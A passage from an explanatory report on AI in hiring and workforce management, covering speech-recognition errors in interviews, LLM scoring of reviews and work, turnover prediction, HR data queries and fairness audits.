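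In the Philippine experiment, the voice agent had technical difficulties in 7% of interviews. A transcript that stops after two questions looks like a poor performance, so the employer has to treat a broken call as missing evidence and arrange another interview.

### Speech recognition, accents and impairments

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

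where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words that the software substitutes, deletes and inserts, and $N$ is the number of words the person said. A low rate can hide a serious mistake. If an applicant says "I have not used Docker" in a 200-word answer and the software drops the "not", the error rate is 0.5%, but the transcript credits her with a skill she has just denied.

Speech recognition is also weak on technical terms. Maity and colleagues publish a transcript, made with OpenAI's Whisper, in which a student describes a project on "life, light fidelity". The student almost certainly said "Li-Fi", short for light fidelity, which transmits data by light. A model that scores only the text may count such an error against the speaker's coherence or grammar.

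Jabarian and Henkel say that accents, intonation, speech rate and background noise are difficult for any voice agent. They also describe the Philippine accent as close to a typical American one, so their results are weak evidence about speakers whose accents differ more from those the software handles well. The overall failure rate of 7% also does not show which applicants experienced the failures. Before relying on transcripts, an employer would have to compare error rates across accents and for people with speech impairments, and let applicants correct their transcripts.

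Even with perfect transcription, the way people speak can still affect their scores. Filatova, Zelenchuk and Filatov (2025), in *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process*, describe an experiment in which GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored Indian and British interview transcripts differently, even after researchers swapped details such as gender and region. Differences in the style of English seem to explain the gap. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) offers a way to test for the effect of hedging, by giving a model pairs of answers to the same question, one confident and one full of phrases such as "I think".

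### How applicants react

When job applicants in the Philippines could choose whether an AI interviewed them, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI, perhaps because it could interview them at once. The choice wasn't entirely neutral, since the AI agent phoned applicants who hadn't replied and asked them to choose. Among applicants who were not given a choice, 5% ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI.

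Applicants were about as willing to recommend the firm after an AI interview as after a human one, though they found the AI conversation less natural. A smaller share reported gender discrimination with the AI (3.3% compared with 6.0%). These figures come from a survey that only 14% of invited applicants completed, and 84 people in the two groups reported discrimination. In a different experiment, which Filatova and colleagues cite, people gave an AI interviewer longer answers, averaging 52 words instead of 33, but rated the interview less interesting and were less willing to repeat it.

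Attitudes also depend on who makes the decision. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) presented 1,919 people with hiring processes in which an AI decided alone, advised a person or screened applicants first. People who considered a process less legitimate were more inclined to withdraw from it (correlation −0.46). Their survey answers may differ from what they would do if they needed the job.

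Letting applicants choose between an AI and a human interviewer can affect who gets hired. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, applicants who chose the AI had lower average test scores than those who chose a person. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, a follow-up study found that offering this choice benefits firms and highly skilled applicants but disadvantages less experienced ones. One possible reason is that recruiters treat the choice itself as a signal.

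Some disabled applicants need an alternative format, which the law may require as an accommodation. Filatova and colleagues found that about four in five applicants to their own system never sent the requested video answers, so they allowed written answers but warned that these would slightly lower the score. Under that rule, a deaf applicant or one with a severe stammer would lose points for using the only format that works for them.

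## Performance evaluation: ratings, reviews and feedback

A performance rating should summarise how well an employee did the job over a period, usually a year, on a scale such as 1 to 5. Employers use ratings to give feedback and to decide pay, promotion and dismissal, and researchers use them to test whether interview scores predict success. According to TechRadar's *How would you feel if AI wrote your performance review?*, a third of managers already use AI for feedback.

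### What managers' ratings get wrong

A rating depends on the manager as well as the employee. Lenient managers give nearly everyone a 4 or 5, and severe ones rarely do. Halo is the effect of one general impression on ratings that should be separate, as when a manager who likes the engineer's presentations also gives her high marks for testing, which he has never checked. A simple model of the score that manager $r$ gives employee $i$ for skill $k$ is

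$$x_{irk} = \theta_{ik} + s_r + h_{ir} + \varepsilon_{irk}$$

where $\theta_{ik}$ is the employee's actual performance, $s_r$ the manager's leniency (negative for a severe manager), $h_{ir}$ the halo, and $\varepsilon_{irk}$ everything else, such as lapses of memory.

Managers also rate what they can see. An engineer who closes fifty small requests leaves more of a record than one who spends a month preventing a breakdown. AI tools make it harder to judge people by their visible work. AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026) reports that managers in Singapore struggle to tell whose thinking went into a piece of work and how much of it AI did. The software company monday.com commissioned the survey behind this finding.

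A model trained on past ratings learns these faults, just as one trained on past hires learns recruiters' preferences. If managers in sales are more lenient than those in engineering, the model can fit its training data better by giving salespeople higher scores. A model that measured $\theta_{ik}$ perfectly would look inaccurate when tested against lenient managers' ratings.

Even when a general-purpose model does the rating, its scale can come from human raters. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, Gemini rated each turn of a conversation, and the researchers then fitted a formula to convert these ratings into scores like those of two experts. The resulting agreement with the experts doesn't show whether their scores were accurate.

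### Drafting a review from notes

A performance review usually covers strengths, weaknesses and goals, and a manager's notes may not contain enough for all of them. AI drafts typically err by filling the gaps with invented detail. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of writing. *HalluPeer* (2026) cites research in which language models wrote detailed feedback on incomplete scientific manuscripts. In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan (2026) examined 80 AI summaries of software bug reports. About 12% contained fabricated content, and about 48% left information out.

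Suppose the engineer's manager kept three notes:

- March: fixed the failing payment tests two days before the release.
- June: two colleagues waited over a week for her code reviews.
- September: trained the support team on the new database.

The table shows a hypothetical review of the kind a model might write from them.

| Sentence in the draft | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In March, she fixed the failing payment tests two days before the release. | Supported | First note |
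| She works well under pressure. | Inferred | One episode suggests it |
| Her fix saved the company an expensive delay. | Invented | No note mentions a delay or its cost |
| In June, two colleagues waited over a week for her code reviews. | Supported | Second note |
| She needs to manage her time better. | Inferred | She may have been on leave or had urgent work |
| In September, she trained the support team on the new database. | Supported | Third note |
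| The team found the session very useful. | Invented | No note records the team's opinion |

The manager can delete the invented sentences but has to decide whether to keep the inferred ones, perhaps by checking whether the engineer was on leave in June. All seven sentences sound reasonable, so a manager who reads the draft only for tone could easily approve them. Flattering inventions are also harmful, because the "expensive delay" could earn the engineer a larger raise than a colleague gets for the same work.

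Software can do part of this checking. *HalluJudge* (2026) describes a system that tests whether AI comments on code have a basis in that code. On projects at the software company Atlassian, it reached an F1 score of 0.85, where 1 would mean flagging every unfounded comment and no others. This kind of check doesn't find notes that the draft left out, so the manager also has to check the draft for each note.

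### Summarising peer feedback

Omission matters most when a model summarizes comments from several colleagues, because the summary can leave out dissent. If five colleagues call an engineer helpful and a sixth writes that she takes credit for other people's work, the summary "colleagues value her helpfulness" fairly represents most of the comments but omits the one the manager most needs to look into. The manager can't tell from the summary that anything is missing.

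An employer could ask the model to list every distinct claim in colleagues' feedback, with the number of people who made it and a link to their words. This preserves dissenting views but can weaken anonymity, since the employee under review may recognise who wrote a lone complaint.

### Scoring work and conversations

Call centres provide some of the most direct evidence on how models score employees' real work. Human reviewers typically check fewer than 5% of calls, while a model can check them all. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) gave 18 models 3,000 real transcripts and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the employee had acknowledged the customer's concern. They then changed a detail that should not matter, such as the employee's name, job title or politeness, and asked again. Their paper, *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance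 System*, comes from Observe.AI, which sells call-scoring systems.

Between 5.4% and 13.0% of the verdicts changed. Adding the employee's past scores changed the most, up to 16.4%, although past scores have no bearing on whether someone acknowledged a concern in this call. An undeserved bad review could therefore lower next year's scores too. Cues in the employee's language, such as a few words of Spanish, also continued to affect verdicts, and telling the models to be fair helped only modestly. These rates count changes in both directions, so they don't show which employees lose out. They also include any changes that would have occurred if the model had scored the same transcript twice.

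Language models can differ widely in how severely they grade student essays. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. On the Portuguese essays, which were worth up to 1,000 points, every model's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the models' average scores differed by up to 219 points. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. Correlation doesn't reveal such differences because it ignores how high or low the scores are overall.

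On the English essays, the best models ranked the work almost as a second trained rater would. Their correlations with one trained rater were 0.51 to 0.69, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 between two trained raters. But the models differed much more than the raters in how harshly they scored. The two raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the scale, while those of the harshest and most lenient of the 11 models differed by 15 to 33%. The range across 11 models would be expected to exceed the gap between two people, but on a fairer measure of spread the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much.

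Models may also compress ratings. On two of the four English essay sets, they were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones. A third set showed no compression and the fourth showed the opposite pattern, so an employer has to check for compression on the kind of work it evaluates.

Models also show halo effects, in which the rating on one criterion influences the ratings on others. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, noticed that GPT-4o sometimes gave identical grades and reasons when it scored several criteria at once. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that models show more halo than trained raters, and scoring each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the models' halo.

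A person's stated identity can also influence a score. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, had 2024 models check answers to multiple-choice questions. Wherever the difference between the sexes was statistically significant, the models more often accepted answers attributed to women, even when the answers were wrong. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasLab*, asked ten models in 12 languages to agree or disagree with general claims about work, and all ten favoured female managers and older workers. These opinions about groups may not carry over to ratings of individuals. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found that nine models differed from people in how severely they rated hate speech and how they used the scale, so these differences are not limited to essays.

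### If the same model rates everyone, are ratings comparable?

Supporters of AI scoring argue that ratings become comparable when the same model rates everyone. There is something to this. When one rater scores both employee $i$ and employee $j$, the rater's leniency cancels out of the difference:

$$x_{ik} - x_{jk} = (\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk}) + (h_i - h_j) + (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})$$

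The engineer would no longer lose out because her manager is severe.

To compare ratings over time, however, an employer has to keep using the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did. An employer who upgraded between two annual reviews could have mistaken such a change for a fall in performance. Keeping the old version isn't always possible, since the provider withdrew Sonnet 4 during Sunkavalli's study. Rescoring a fixed set of work after each update can reveal such shifts, and 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study.

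The leniency distorts comparisons between employees unless the model is equally lenient with everyone. Llama 4 Maverick scored one set of English essays 39% of the scale below the human raters and another only 8% below. If its severity varies as much between jobs, the scores of an engineer and a salesperson are not comparable. The call-centre results suggest that severity can also differ between two people in the same job because of irrelevant details about them.

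The model also needs equally good evidence about each employee, but one manager may keep forty notes and another only three. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a case where the log was missing one of an employee's replies. The model scored the employee 0 for proactivity, while human experts inferred from the context that the score should be 1. Both scores were in effect guesses. A safer system would return "no evidence", as Gemini could in the study of durable skills.

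Ratings that are comparable across teams can still be wrong. Different managers make different mistakes, so an employee whom one manager underrates may do better under the next. But if every team uses a model that undervalues quiet preventive work, employees who do that work will be underrated even if they change teams. As in résumé screening, averaging repeated runs doesn't correct this error.

The argument is strongest for a single task with a fixed model version and complete records, such as checking whether every call-centre employee gave the same legal notice.

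### Recommending pay, promotion and dismissal

A manager who asks a model "Why should we let her go?" has already supplied the conclusion. The model may collect only the facts that fit, such as the late code reviews, and leave out the payment tests. Asking it to argue the opposite case from the same notes can help guard against this. Guey and colleagues tested models on both each claim and its opposite. The models rejected claims they disfavoured more strongly than they endorsed the opposite claims, so using only one wording would have misrepresented the strength of their preferences.

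A model that rates people fairly may still recommend unfair pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model rated women as more qualified than men with the same résumé but recommended paying them less. Sorokovikova and colleagues asked four models what salary an applicant should request, changing only the applicant's stated sex, ethnicity or migrant status. The suggested salaries differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons between groups and were substantially lower for women in various cases. Both studies concern starting salaries, but an employer who uses a model to suggest raises should test for the same pattern.

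Ratings clustered in the middle can lower average pay. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 people made tools in the video game Minecraft for pay that depended on a manager's rating. Human managers gave the top grade 46% of the time, although only 31% of workers gave themselves that grade, which suggests leniency. A rule-based automated manager gave the middle grade 88% of the time and the top grade 1%. The middle grade paid 20 cents and the top grade 50, so workers averaged 18 cents a round under the automated manager, compared with 29 under human managers. The automated manager was not a language model, but any rater that avoids the top grade would have this effect.

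None of these experiments tested recommendations to promote or dismiss someone. But Sunkavalli's results are a reason for caution about any fixed cutoff. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays despite their passing human scores. Correcting its average with 100 human-scored essays reduced that to 10%, but the model then passed 16% that should have failed. People would lose their jobs if a dismissal system made similar errors, and EU law restricts fully automated dismissal decisions.

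### How workers respond to AI feedback

The best-known field experiment on AI feedback, *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021), predates LLM tools. In it, 265 employees of a financial services company received feedback from an AI system or a human manager, and the company separately randomised which source it told them the feedback came from. Employees who received AI feedback performed 12.9% better than those who received a manager's feedback, probably because the AI system identified more mistakes and suggested more corrections. But employees told that their feedback came from AI performed 5.4% worse than those told it came from a manager. This loss was smaller among long-serving staff.

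An average gain can also hide harm to the best workers. *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence Feedback for Worker Productivity* describes an older field experiment in which an AI supervisor made the lowest-ranked sales workers more productive and the highest-ranked less productive.

The evidence on feedback from language models comes mostly from classrooms and hypothetical situations. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 with nine teaching assistants on 90 student answers about computer code. The model's feedback was better on average, though one assistant often wrote the best. The paper also cites an experiment with 257 programming students in which almost all the benefits of GPT-4's feedback disappeared when the students stopped receiving it. An employer who wants staff to improve should therefore check how they perform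 without the model's feedback.

Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, asked 192 Hungarian employees to imagine receiving a performance review. Everyone read the same text, but the researchers described its origin in four ways. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Reaction | Manager wrote it | Manager wrote it, AI refined it | AI wrote it, manager approved it | AI wrote it alone |
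|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would correct the mistake | 6.02 | 5.56 | 5.18 | 4.43 |
| Would ask the manager for help | 5.31 | 4.82 | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Effect on relationship with manager | 4.69 | 4.22 | 3.98 | 3.23 |
| Effect on motivation | 4.79 | 4.68 | 4.30 | 3.66 |

Reactions to feedback that a manager wrote and AI refined did not differ significantly from reactions to feedback written by a manager alone. Real employees might react less strongly, because the experiment drew attention to the source and the feedback had no consequences. However, 36% of participants later misidentified the source, and the differences were larger among those who identified it correctly.

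People may also work differently when they know that an AI will judge them. Almog and colleagues paid 208 online workers to write captions for pictures, and told some that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the others that a person would. The workers who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions and pasted text into 20% of them, compared with 10% in the other group. Both human graders and GPT-4o rated their captions lower in quality than the other group's captions of the same length. The AI grading cost $11.67 and the human grading $6,480, so employers have a strong incentive to accept some loss of quality.

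Workers may not protest even when an automated manager treats them worse. In the Minecraft experiment, workers under the rule-based manager earned about 40% less than those under human managers but considered their treatment just as fair. A second automated manager cut pay by 60%, and workers felt less motivated and less fairly treated. An employer therefore can't take a lack of complaints as evidence that an AI's ratings are right.

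## Workforce analytics: prediction, description and cause

Employers combine employee records to study the workforce as a whole. They ask three kinds of questions: descriptive, such as how many engineers left last year; predictive, such as which engineers are likely to leave next year; and causal, such as whether a raise or shorter hours would make them stay.

Describing turnover, predicting it and finding its cause are separate problems, and solving one doesn't solve the next. If 18% of engineers left last year, compared with 10% of all staff, that doesn't show which engineers will leave. A forecast might correctly single out engineers who work overtime without showing that less overtime would keep them. Overtime may drive people out, but a team that has just lost half its members will also work overtime, and the rest may leave for the same reason as the others, which banning overtime would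 not remove.

Research on turnover often blurs the distinction between prediction and cause. *Retention Is All You Need* (2023) lists overtime, stock options and monthly income as the "top contributing reasons" for departures because a predictive model relied on them most. *Network Contagion in Financial Labor Markets* (2025), a study of Hong Kong, attributes 43.6% of its models' predictive importance to characteristics of the firm, 39.6% to signals from connected people and firms, and 12.5% to the employee's own job history. These results show which factors help forecast departures, but not which ones a manager could change or what effect changing them would have.

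### Language models and ordinary models on tables

Qin and colleagues describe many machine-learning methods for predicting turnover and call the results remarkable. A large part of this research uses one public table, the IBM attrition dataset, which has 1,470 rows and 35 columns such as age, salary, overtime and job satisfaction. Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, lists the data as fictional, created by IBM. A model that does well on the table has therefore learned the patterns that IBM put into it, which may differ from those in a real company. *IBM Employee Attrition Analysis* (2020) nevertheless uses the table to look for the main reasons employees resign, and reports that frequent travellers were 2.4 times as likely to leave as people who rarely travelled.

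Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Predict Employee Attrition?*, used this table for the most direct comparison between a language model and ordinary statistical models. They trained GPT-3.5 and seven other models on 80% of the rows and tested them on the remaining 294, of which 47 were leavers. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged people who leave, with recall, the share of leavers flagged. The study averages these measures over leavers and stayers, weighted by group size, so recall equals accuracy. The first row of the table can be calculated from the number of leavers alone.

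| Method | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict that nobody leaves | 84% | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression | 76% | 0.78 |
| XGBoost | 80% | 0.80 |
| Support vector machine | 83% | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, trained on the table | 94% | 0.92 |

None of the ordinary models is more accurate than predicting that everyone stays (first row), though unlike that rule they do find some leavers. GPT-3.5's published figures are far better but inconsistent. The study reports a weighted precision of 0.91, whereas a model with 94% accuracy on these 294 people would have a weighted precision of at least 0.93. The figures may describe only the stayers, in which case predicting that nobody leaves would score an F1 of 0.91, almost the same as GPT-3.5.

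GPT-3.5's training data may also have included the answers. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) found evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised at least parts of every tested table that was publicly available online before 2021. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examined five papers that tested language models on such tables and found that none had checked for this problem.

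Newer models do poorly on the IBM data when they haven't been trained on it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) turned the records into short descriptions and asked models whether each person was likely to leave soon. GPT-5.2 was right in 58 to 62% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 48% and Gemini 3 Pro in 46%. These figures aren't comparable with the 84% above because the researchers selected the cases to include a mix of leavers and stayers. The prompt also left out how common leaving was. In the same study, a prompt about bank customers included the base rate and many models exceeded 80%, but the tasks also differ in other ways. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes gave different reasons for the same forecast.

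Which kind of model an employer should use depends largely on how much data it has. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) compared five small language models with TabPFN-3 Plus, a model built for tables, on data from several fields. With no examples, the larger language models came close to TabPFN with 16 examples. But most of their improvement from examples came from the first 16, while TabPFN's AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, rose from 0.70 with four examples to 0.85 with 64. The language models did better than TabPFN when the information was in free text. Given only the text columns, GPT-4o-mini reached an AUC of 0.69 with no examples, while TabPFN reached 0.54 with 16 examples.

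A company that loses 500 people a year has far more than 64 examples, so an ordinary model is the sensible starting point. A language model could help by turning exit interviews or survey comments into data columns for the ordinary model. A company with 40 employees has too few departures to train an ordinary model or to check whether a language model's forecasts are accurate.

### How predictable are real departures?

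Liu and Ge (2025), in *Employee Turnover Prediction*, used the public career profiles of 87,070 people in information technology at 753 companies. They trained 12 methods, none of them a language model, on earlier years and tested them on departures in 2016. An employer would likewise have to predict future departures from past data. For departures within six months, their own method had an AUC of 0.704, compared with 0.696 for gradient boosting, a standard method, and 0.630 for logistic regression. Their method did much better at the top of the ranking, where 24 of its 30 highest-ranked people left, compared with 16 of 30 for gradient boosting. An employer's internal records might allow better forecasts than public profiles do.

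Small samples can make departures look more predictable than they are. *WELD* (2025) describes a dataset of facial emotions recorded at work from 27 people, 14 of whom left. A model using each person's first 30 active days predicted who would leave with an AUC of 0.786. When the researchers accounted for how long each person stayed, the equivalent measure fell to 0.52, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They do not present the emotion signals as a stand-alone predictor.

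### What a flag means

Suppose that 10% of the company's 5,000 employees will leave next year, and that a tool correctly flags 70% of those who leave and wrongly flags 20% of those who stay.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Stay | 900 | 3,600 | 4,500 |
| Total | 1,250 | 3,750 | 5,000 |

The chance that a flagged employee will leave is

$$P(\text{leave} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = 0.28$$

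So 72% of the flagged employees would have stayed. There are nine times as many stayers as leavers, so the tool flags more people by wrongly flagging a fifth of the stayers than by correctly flagging most of the leavers. The flag is still informative, since only 4% of the unflagged employees leave. A tool with these error rates would normally have an AUC of at least 0.75, which is better than any method in Liu and Ge's test.

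How managers act on the flags matters more than the 28% precision. A friendly conversation about someone's plans does little harm if the flag is wrong. A $2,000 bonus for every flagged employee costs $2.5 million, of which $1.8 million goes to people who would have stayed anyway. Liu and Ge cite a conservative estimate of $15,000 for the cost of losing an employee. By that estimate, the bonus pays for itself only if at least 167 of the 350 employees who would have left, or nearly half, stay because of it.

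Managers can also do harm if they stop training or promoting people who "are going to leave anyway". The 900 loyal employees lose out, and some will leave because of it, which will make the forecast seem correct in next year's records. If managers instead persuade a flagged engineer to stay, a useful warning will look like a mistake in the records. Once managers act on the flags, the employer can no longer measure the tool's accuracy just by counting departures.

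### What would make them stay

The people most likely to leave aren't always the ones an employer can persuade. For employees with characteristics $x$, the effect of an offer is

$$\tau(x) = P(\text{leave} \mid x, \text{no offer}) - P(\text{leave} \mid x, \text{offer})$$

Suppose engineers who have already interviewed elsewhere leave 60% of the time without a raise and 58% of the time with one. For engineers who feel underpaid but haven't started looking, the figures are 20% and 10%. A turnover model would rank the first group as the higher risk, but giving 100 raises would keep two people in that group and ten in the second.

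An employer can estimate this effect by making the offer to a random half of the flagged employees. With 625 people in each half, a fall in departures from 28% to 23% would be only just distinguishable from chance, so a smaller company would need a larger effect or several years of data. Introducing a policy in some offices before others can also help, provided the employer doesn't start with the offices where morale is already improving. A language model with access only to last year's records can suggest explanations to test this way, but it can't establish which is right.

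### Asking an HR database in plain language

A language model can translate descriptive questions into database queries for managers who can't write their own. These questions seem safer, but HR terms often have several meanings. If a department has five contractors and 50 employees, of whom 10 work half-time and three are on parental leave, its correct "headcount" depends on the definition. It is 50 if the query counts all employees, 47 if it excludes those on leave, 55 if it includes contractors, and 45 if it counts two half-time employees as one.

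"Turnover" has the same problem. *Employee turnover prediction and retention policies design* (Ribes, 2017) divides it into resignations, departures initiated by the company, and retirements. If the 500 departures consist of 300 resignations, 120 dismissals and 80 retirements, turnover is 10% when all departures are counted and 6% when only resignations are. A manager who compares her department's resignation rate with the company's total turnover rate may wrongly conclude that her department keeps its staff better than the rest of the company.

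A query can also be wrong under every definition and still return a plausible number. If the model links the table of employees to a table of training courses and counts the rows, an engineer who took three courses counts as three people. A reader might not notice that a headcount of 63 is wrong for a department of 50.

*Large Language Models for Predictive Analysis* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,130 data-analysis questions, 80 of them about HR data. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 24.1 out of 28 on measures such as relevance and clarity, graded mostly by GPT-4 Turbo. Its code ran without errors 87% of the time, but 51% of its programs skipped steps such as handling missing values, which can make the answer wrong even when the code runs.

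Newer models write better code, but there is little evidence of how well they answer HR questions. MLJAR's *HR Employee Attrition Analysis in Python*, a software vendor's page, gives GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and two other models 10 out of 10 on a single analysis. The task was to calculate an attrition rate, plot it by department and job role, and make two simple comparisons. The request named the file and left little room for interpretation, so a perfect score doesn't show how the models handle a term like "headcount" in a database with dozens of tables.

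Better models alone can't remove this ambiguity, because the right definition depends on what the manager wants to know. The employer can write one definition for each common term and have the system display it beside every answer, with the date and the groups included. An analyst can also test the system on 50 typical questions with known answers, and repeat the test whenever the model or the database changes.

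### Sorting comments and extracting skills

Language models can sort thousands of survey comments by topic, which few HR departments have time to do by hand. Even a fairly accurate model can distort the totals. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are about pay, and the model finds 80% of them but also wrongly labels 5% of the others as being about pay. It then counts 125 comments about pay, 45 of them wrongly.

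If people check a random sample, the employer can correct the total. With $q$ as the share of comments the model labels, $s$ as the share of true cases it finds and $f$ as its false-alarm rate, the estimated true share is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.125 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 0.10$$

This corrects the total without showing which labels are wrong. The error rates may also differ between groups, for example if the model misses sarcasm or misreads comments written in the employee's second language. An apparent difference in morale between two offices could then come from the model's errors, so the employer has to check a sample of comments from each office.

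Language models have made substantial errors on related tasks. *Evaluating Modeling Approaches for Experience-Level Classification in Job Description* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on sorting job advertisements by the experience they required. The model scored 0.64 out of 1 with a few examples in the prompt and 0.72 after training on 1,000. Sorting employee complaints may be harder, because employees usually state their complaints less openly than job advertisements state their requirements.

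Employers also use models to extract skills from résumés and project notes into a database, which they can search for everyone who knows Docker, for example. The model can miss a skill or credit someone with one that the documents don't support. Models often made the second error when Roy and colleagues removed required skills from résumés, and in a skills database it would send managers to people who can't do the work. The database can also omit the skills of experts who never wrote down what they know, so employees need to be able to see and correct their entries.

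### Simulated employees

In *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy*, Vaid and Whillans (2026) propose using language models to forecast how staff will react to a policy before the employer introduces it. Each consenting employee would have a simulated copy, built from HR records, psychological questionnaires and digital activity such as calendars. The simulation would run through successive workdays. Managers could use the same simulated workforce to compare three ways of introducing an AI tool, and interview the copies about each.

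Vaid and Whillans cite earlier studies, which found that language models can reproduce people's stated attitudes, personality profiles and choices in economic games when given information about those people. Reproducing someone's survey answers is easier than forecasting how their work will change over several months. Vaid and Whillans say they have validated such a platform but report no results in the article. They list what a validation would need to show, including realistic average moods, realistic day-to-day variation and, most importantly, the known effects of past policy changes.

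For example, a company that once allowed home working in half of its offices could give the simulation only the data from before the change. It could then compare the forecast fall in resignations with the actual one. Without such a test, the company may not know whether the simulation merely reflects common beliefs about home working in the model's training text.

Even a validated simulation may not represent the whole workforce. Vaid and Whillans warn that employees who agree to take part may trust management more or feel more secure in their jobs, so a policy designed around simulations of them could fail for everyone else. Language models also tend to simulate Western, educated populations better than others. The researchers see the simulation as a way to choose which policies to pilot, and still rely on real employees for the final test.

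### Privacy in small teams

Removing names from employee data doesn't make it anonymous. In a team of six, "a woman in her fifties who joined in 2019" is probably one person, and a comment that mentions returning from parental leave may identify its writer to every colleague. A language model can rewrite the comment to disguise its style, but colleagues could still identify the writer from the mention of leave.

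Averages can also reveal individual answers. Suppose that the team of six rates its manager 3.5 out of 5 on average, and that the five men in the team give an average of 4.0. The only woman's rating must be

$$6 \times 3.5 - 5 \times 4.0 = 1$$

A rule that hides results for fewer than five people would allow both averages. A chatbot makes it easier to uncover the hidden results, even by accident, because a manager can keep asking about slightly different groups. The system therefore has to compare each question with earlier ones, or restrict managers to a fixed set of groups whose averages can't be used to work out a result for fewer than five people.

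Employees may also object when their employer reuses data they gave for another purpose. Someone who reports stress in a wellbeing survey doesn't expect it to raise her turnover score. For simulated employees, Vaid and Whillans recommend renewed consent for each substantially new use, a log of every query and technical barriers that keep the outputs out of performance reviews and disciplinary decisions. The same precautions make sense for turnover forecasts. But consent alone is weak protection, because an employee may find it hard to refuse her employer.

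## Fairness: what it can mean and what audits find

Employers compare groups of people to find out whether a screener is fair, but a screener can meet one standard of fairness while failing another.

Equal treatment requires the same verdict when only the applicant's group changes, for instance when a résumé carries a woman's name instead of a man's. Equal selection rates require the screener to advance about the same share of each group. Equal error rates require it to reject about the same share of the qualified people in each group. If $D = 1$ means that the screener advances someone and $Q = 1$ that the person is qualified, selection rates for groups $a$ and $b$ are equal when

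$$P(D=1 \mid a) = P(D=1 \mid b)$$

and error rates among the qualified are equal when

$$P(D=0 \mid Q=1, a) = P(D=0 \mid Q=1, b)$$

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for backend jobs, and 60 in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. The table compares three hypothetical screeners.

| Screener | Advanced from A | Advanced from B | Qualified people rejected, A | Qualified people rejected, B |
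|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly accurate | 60 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Same number from each group | 45 | 45 | 25% | 0% |
| Looks for the usual wording | 54 | 18 | 10% | 40% |

If groups A and B are the same size but have 60 and 30 qualified applicants, a screener that applies the same standard to everyone and makes no mistakes will advance group A twice as often. To advance 45 people from each group, a screener would have to reject 15 qualified people from group A and accept 15 unqualified people from group B, so an applicant's group would affect the decision. Another screener might advance only qualified people who describe their skills in the usual terms, which 90% of qualified applicants in group A and 60% in group B do. Changing an applicant's name would never change its decision, but it would reject qualified members of group B four times as often as those of group A.

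An accurate screener can produce equal selection rates only if both groups contain the same share of qualified people. An employer rarely knows those shares, which is one reason auditors mostly test treatment or selection rates.

### Gaps and ratios

The callback gap is the difference, in percentage points, between two groups' selection rates. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so 1 means equal rates.

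The same gap between two groups' selection rates can give very different ratios. If a screener advances 90% of one group and 87% of another, the gap is 3 points and the ratio is 87/90, or 0.97. If it advances 10% and 7%, the gap is still 3 points but the ratio is 0.70. A high ratio can also hide a disadvantage. In the first example, the screener rejects 10% of one group and 13% of the other, which makes rejection 30% more likely for members of the second group. An auditor should therefore publish the selection rates as well as the gap or ratio.

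### An audit of 14 models

A paired-résumé audit tests equal treatment by changing one irrelevant detail, usually the name, and comparing the decisions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran such an audit on 14 models, using 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. The researchers also tested 13 of the models for gender bias, using 48,048 pairs of one man and one woman.

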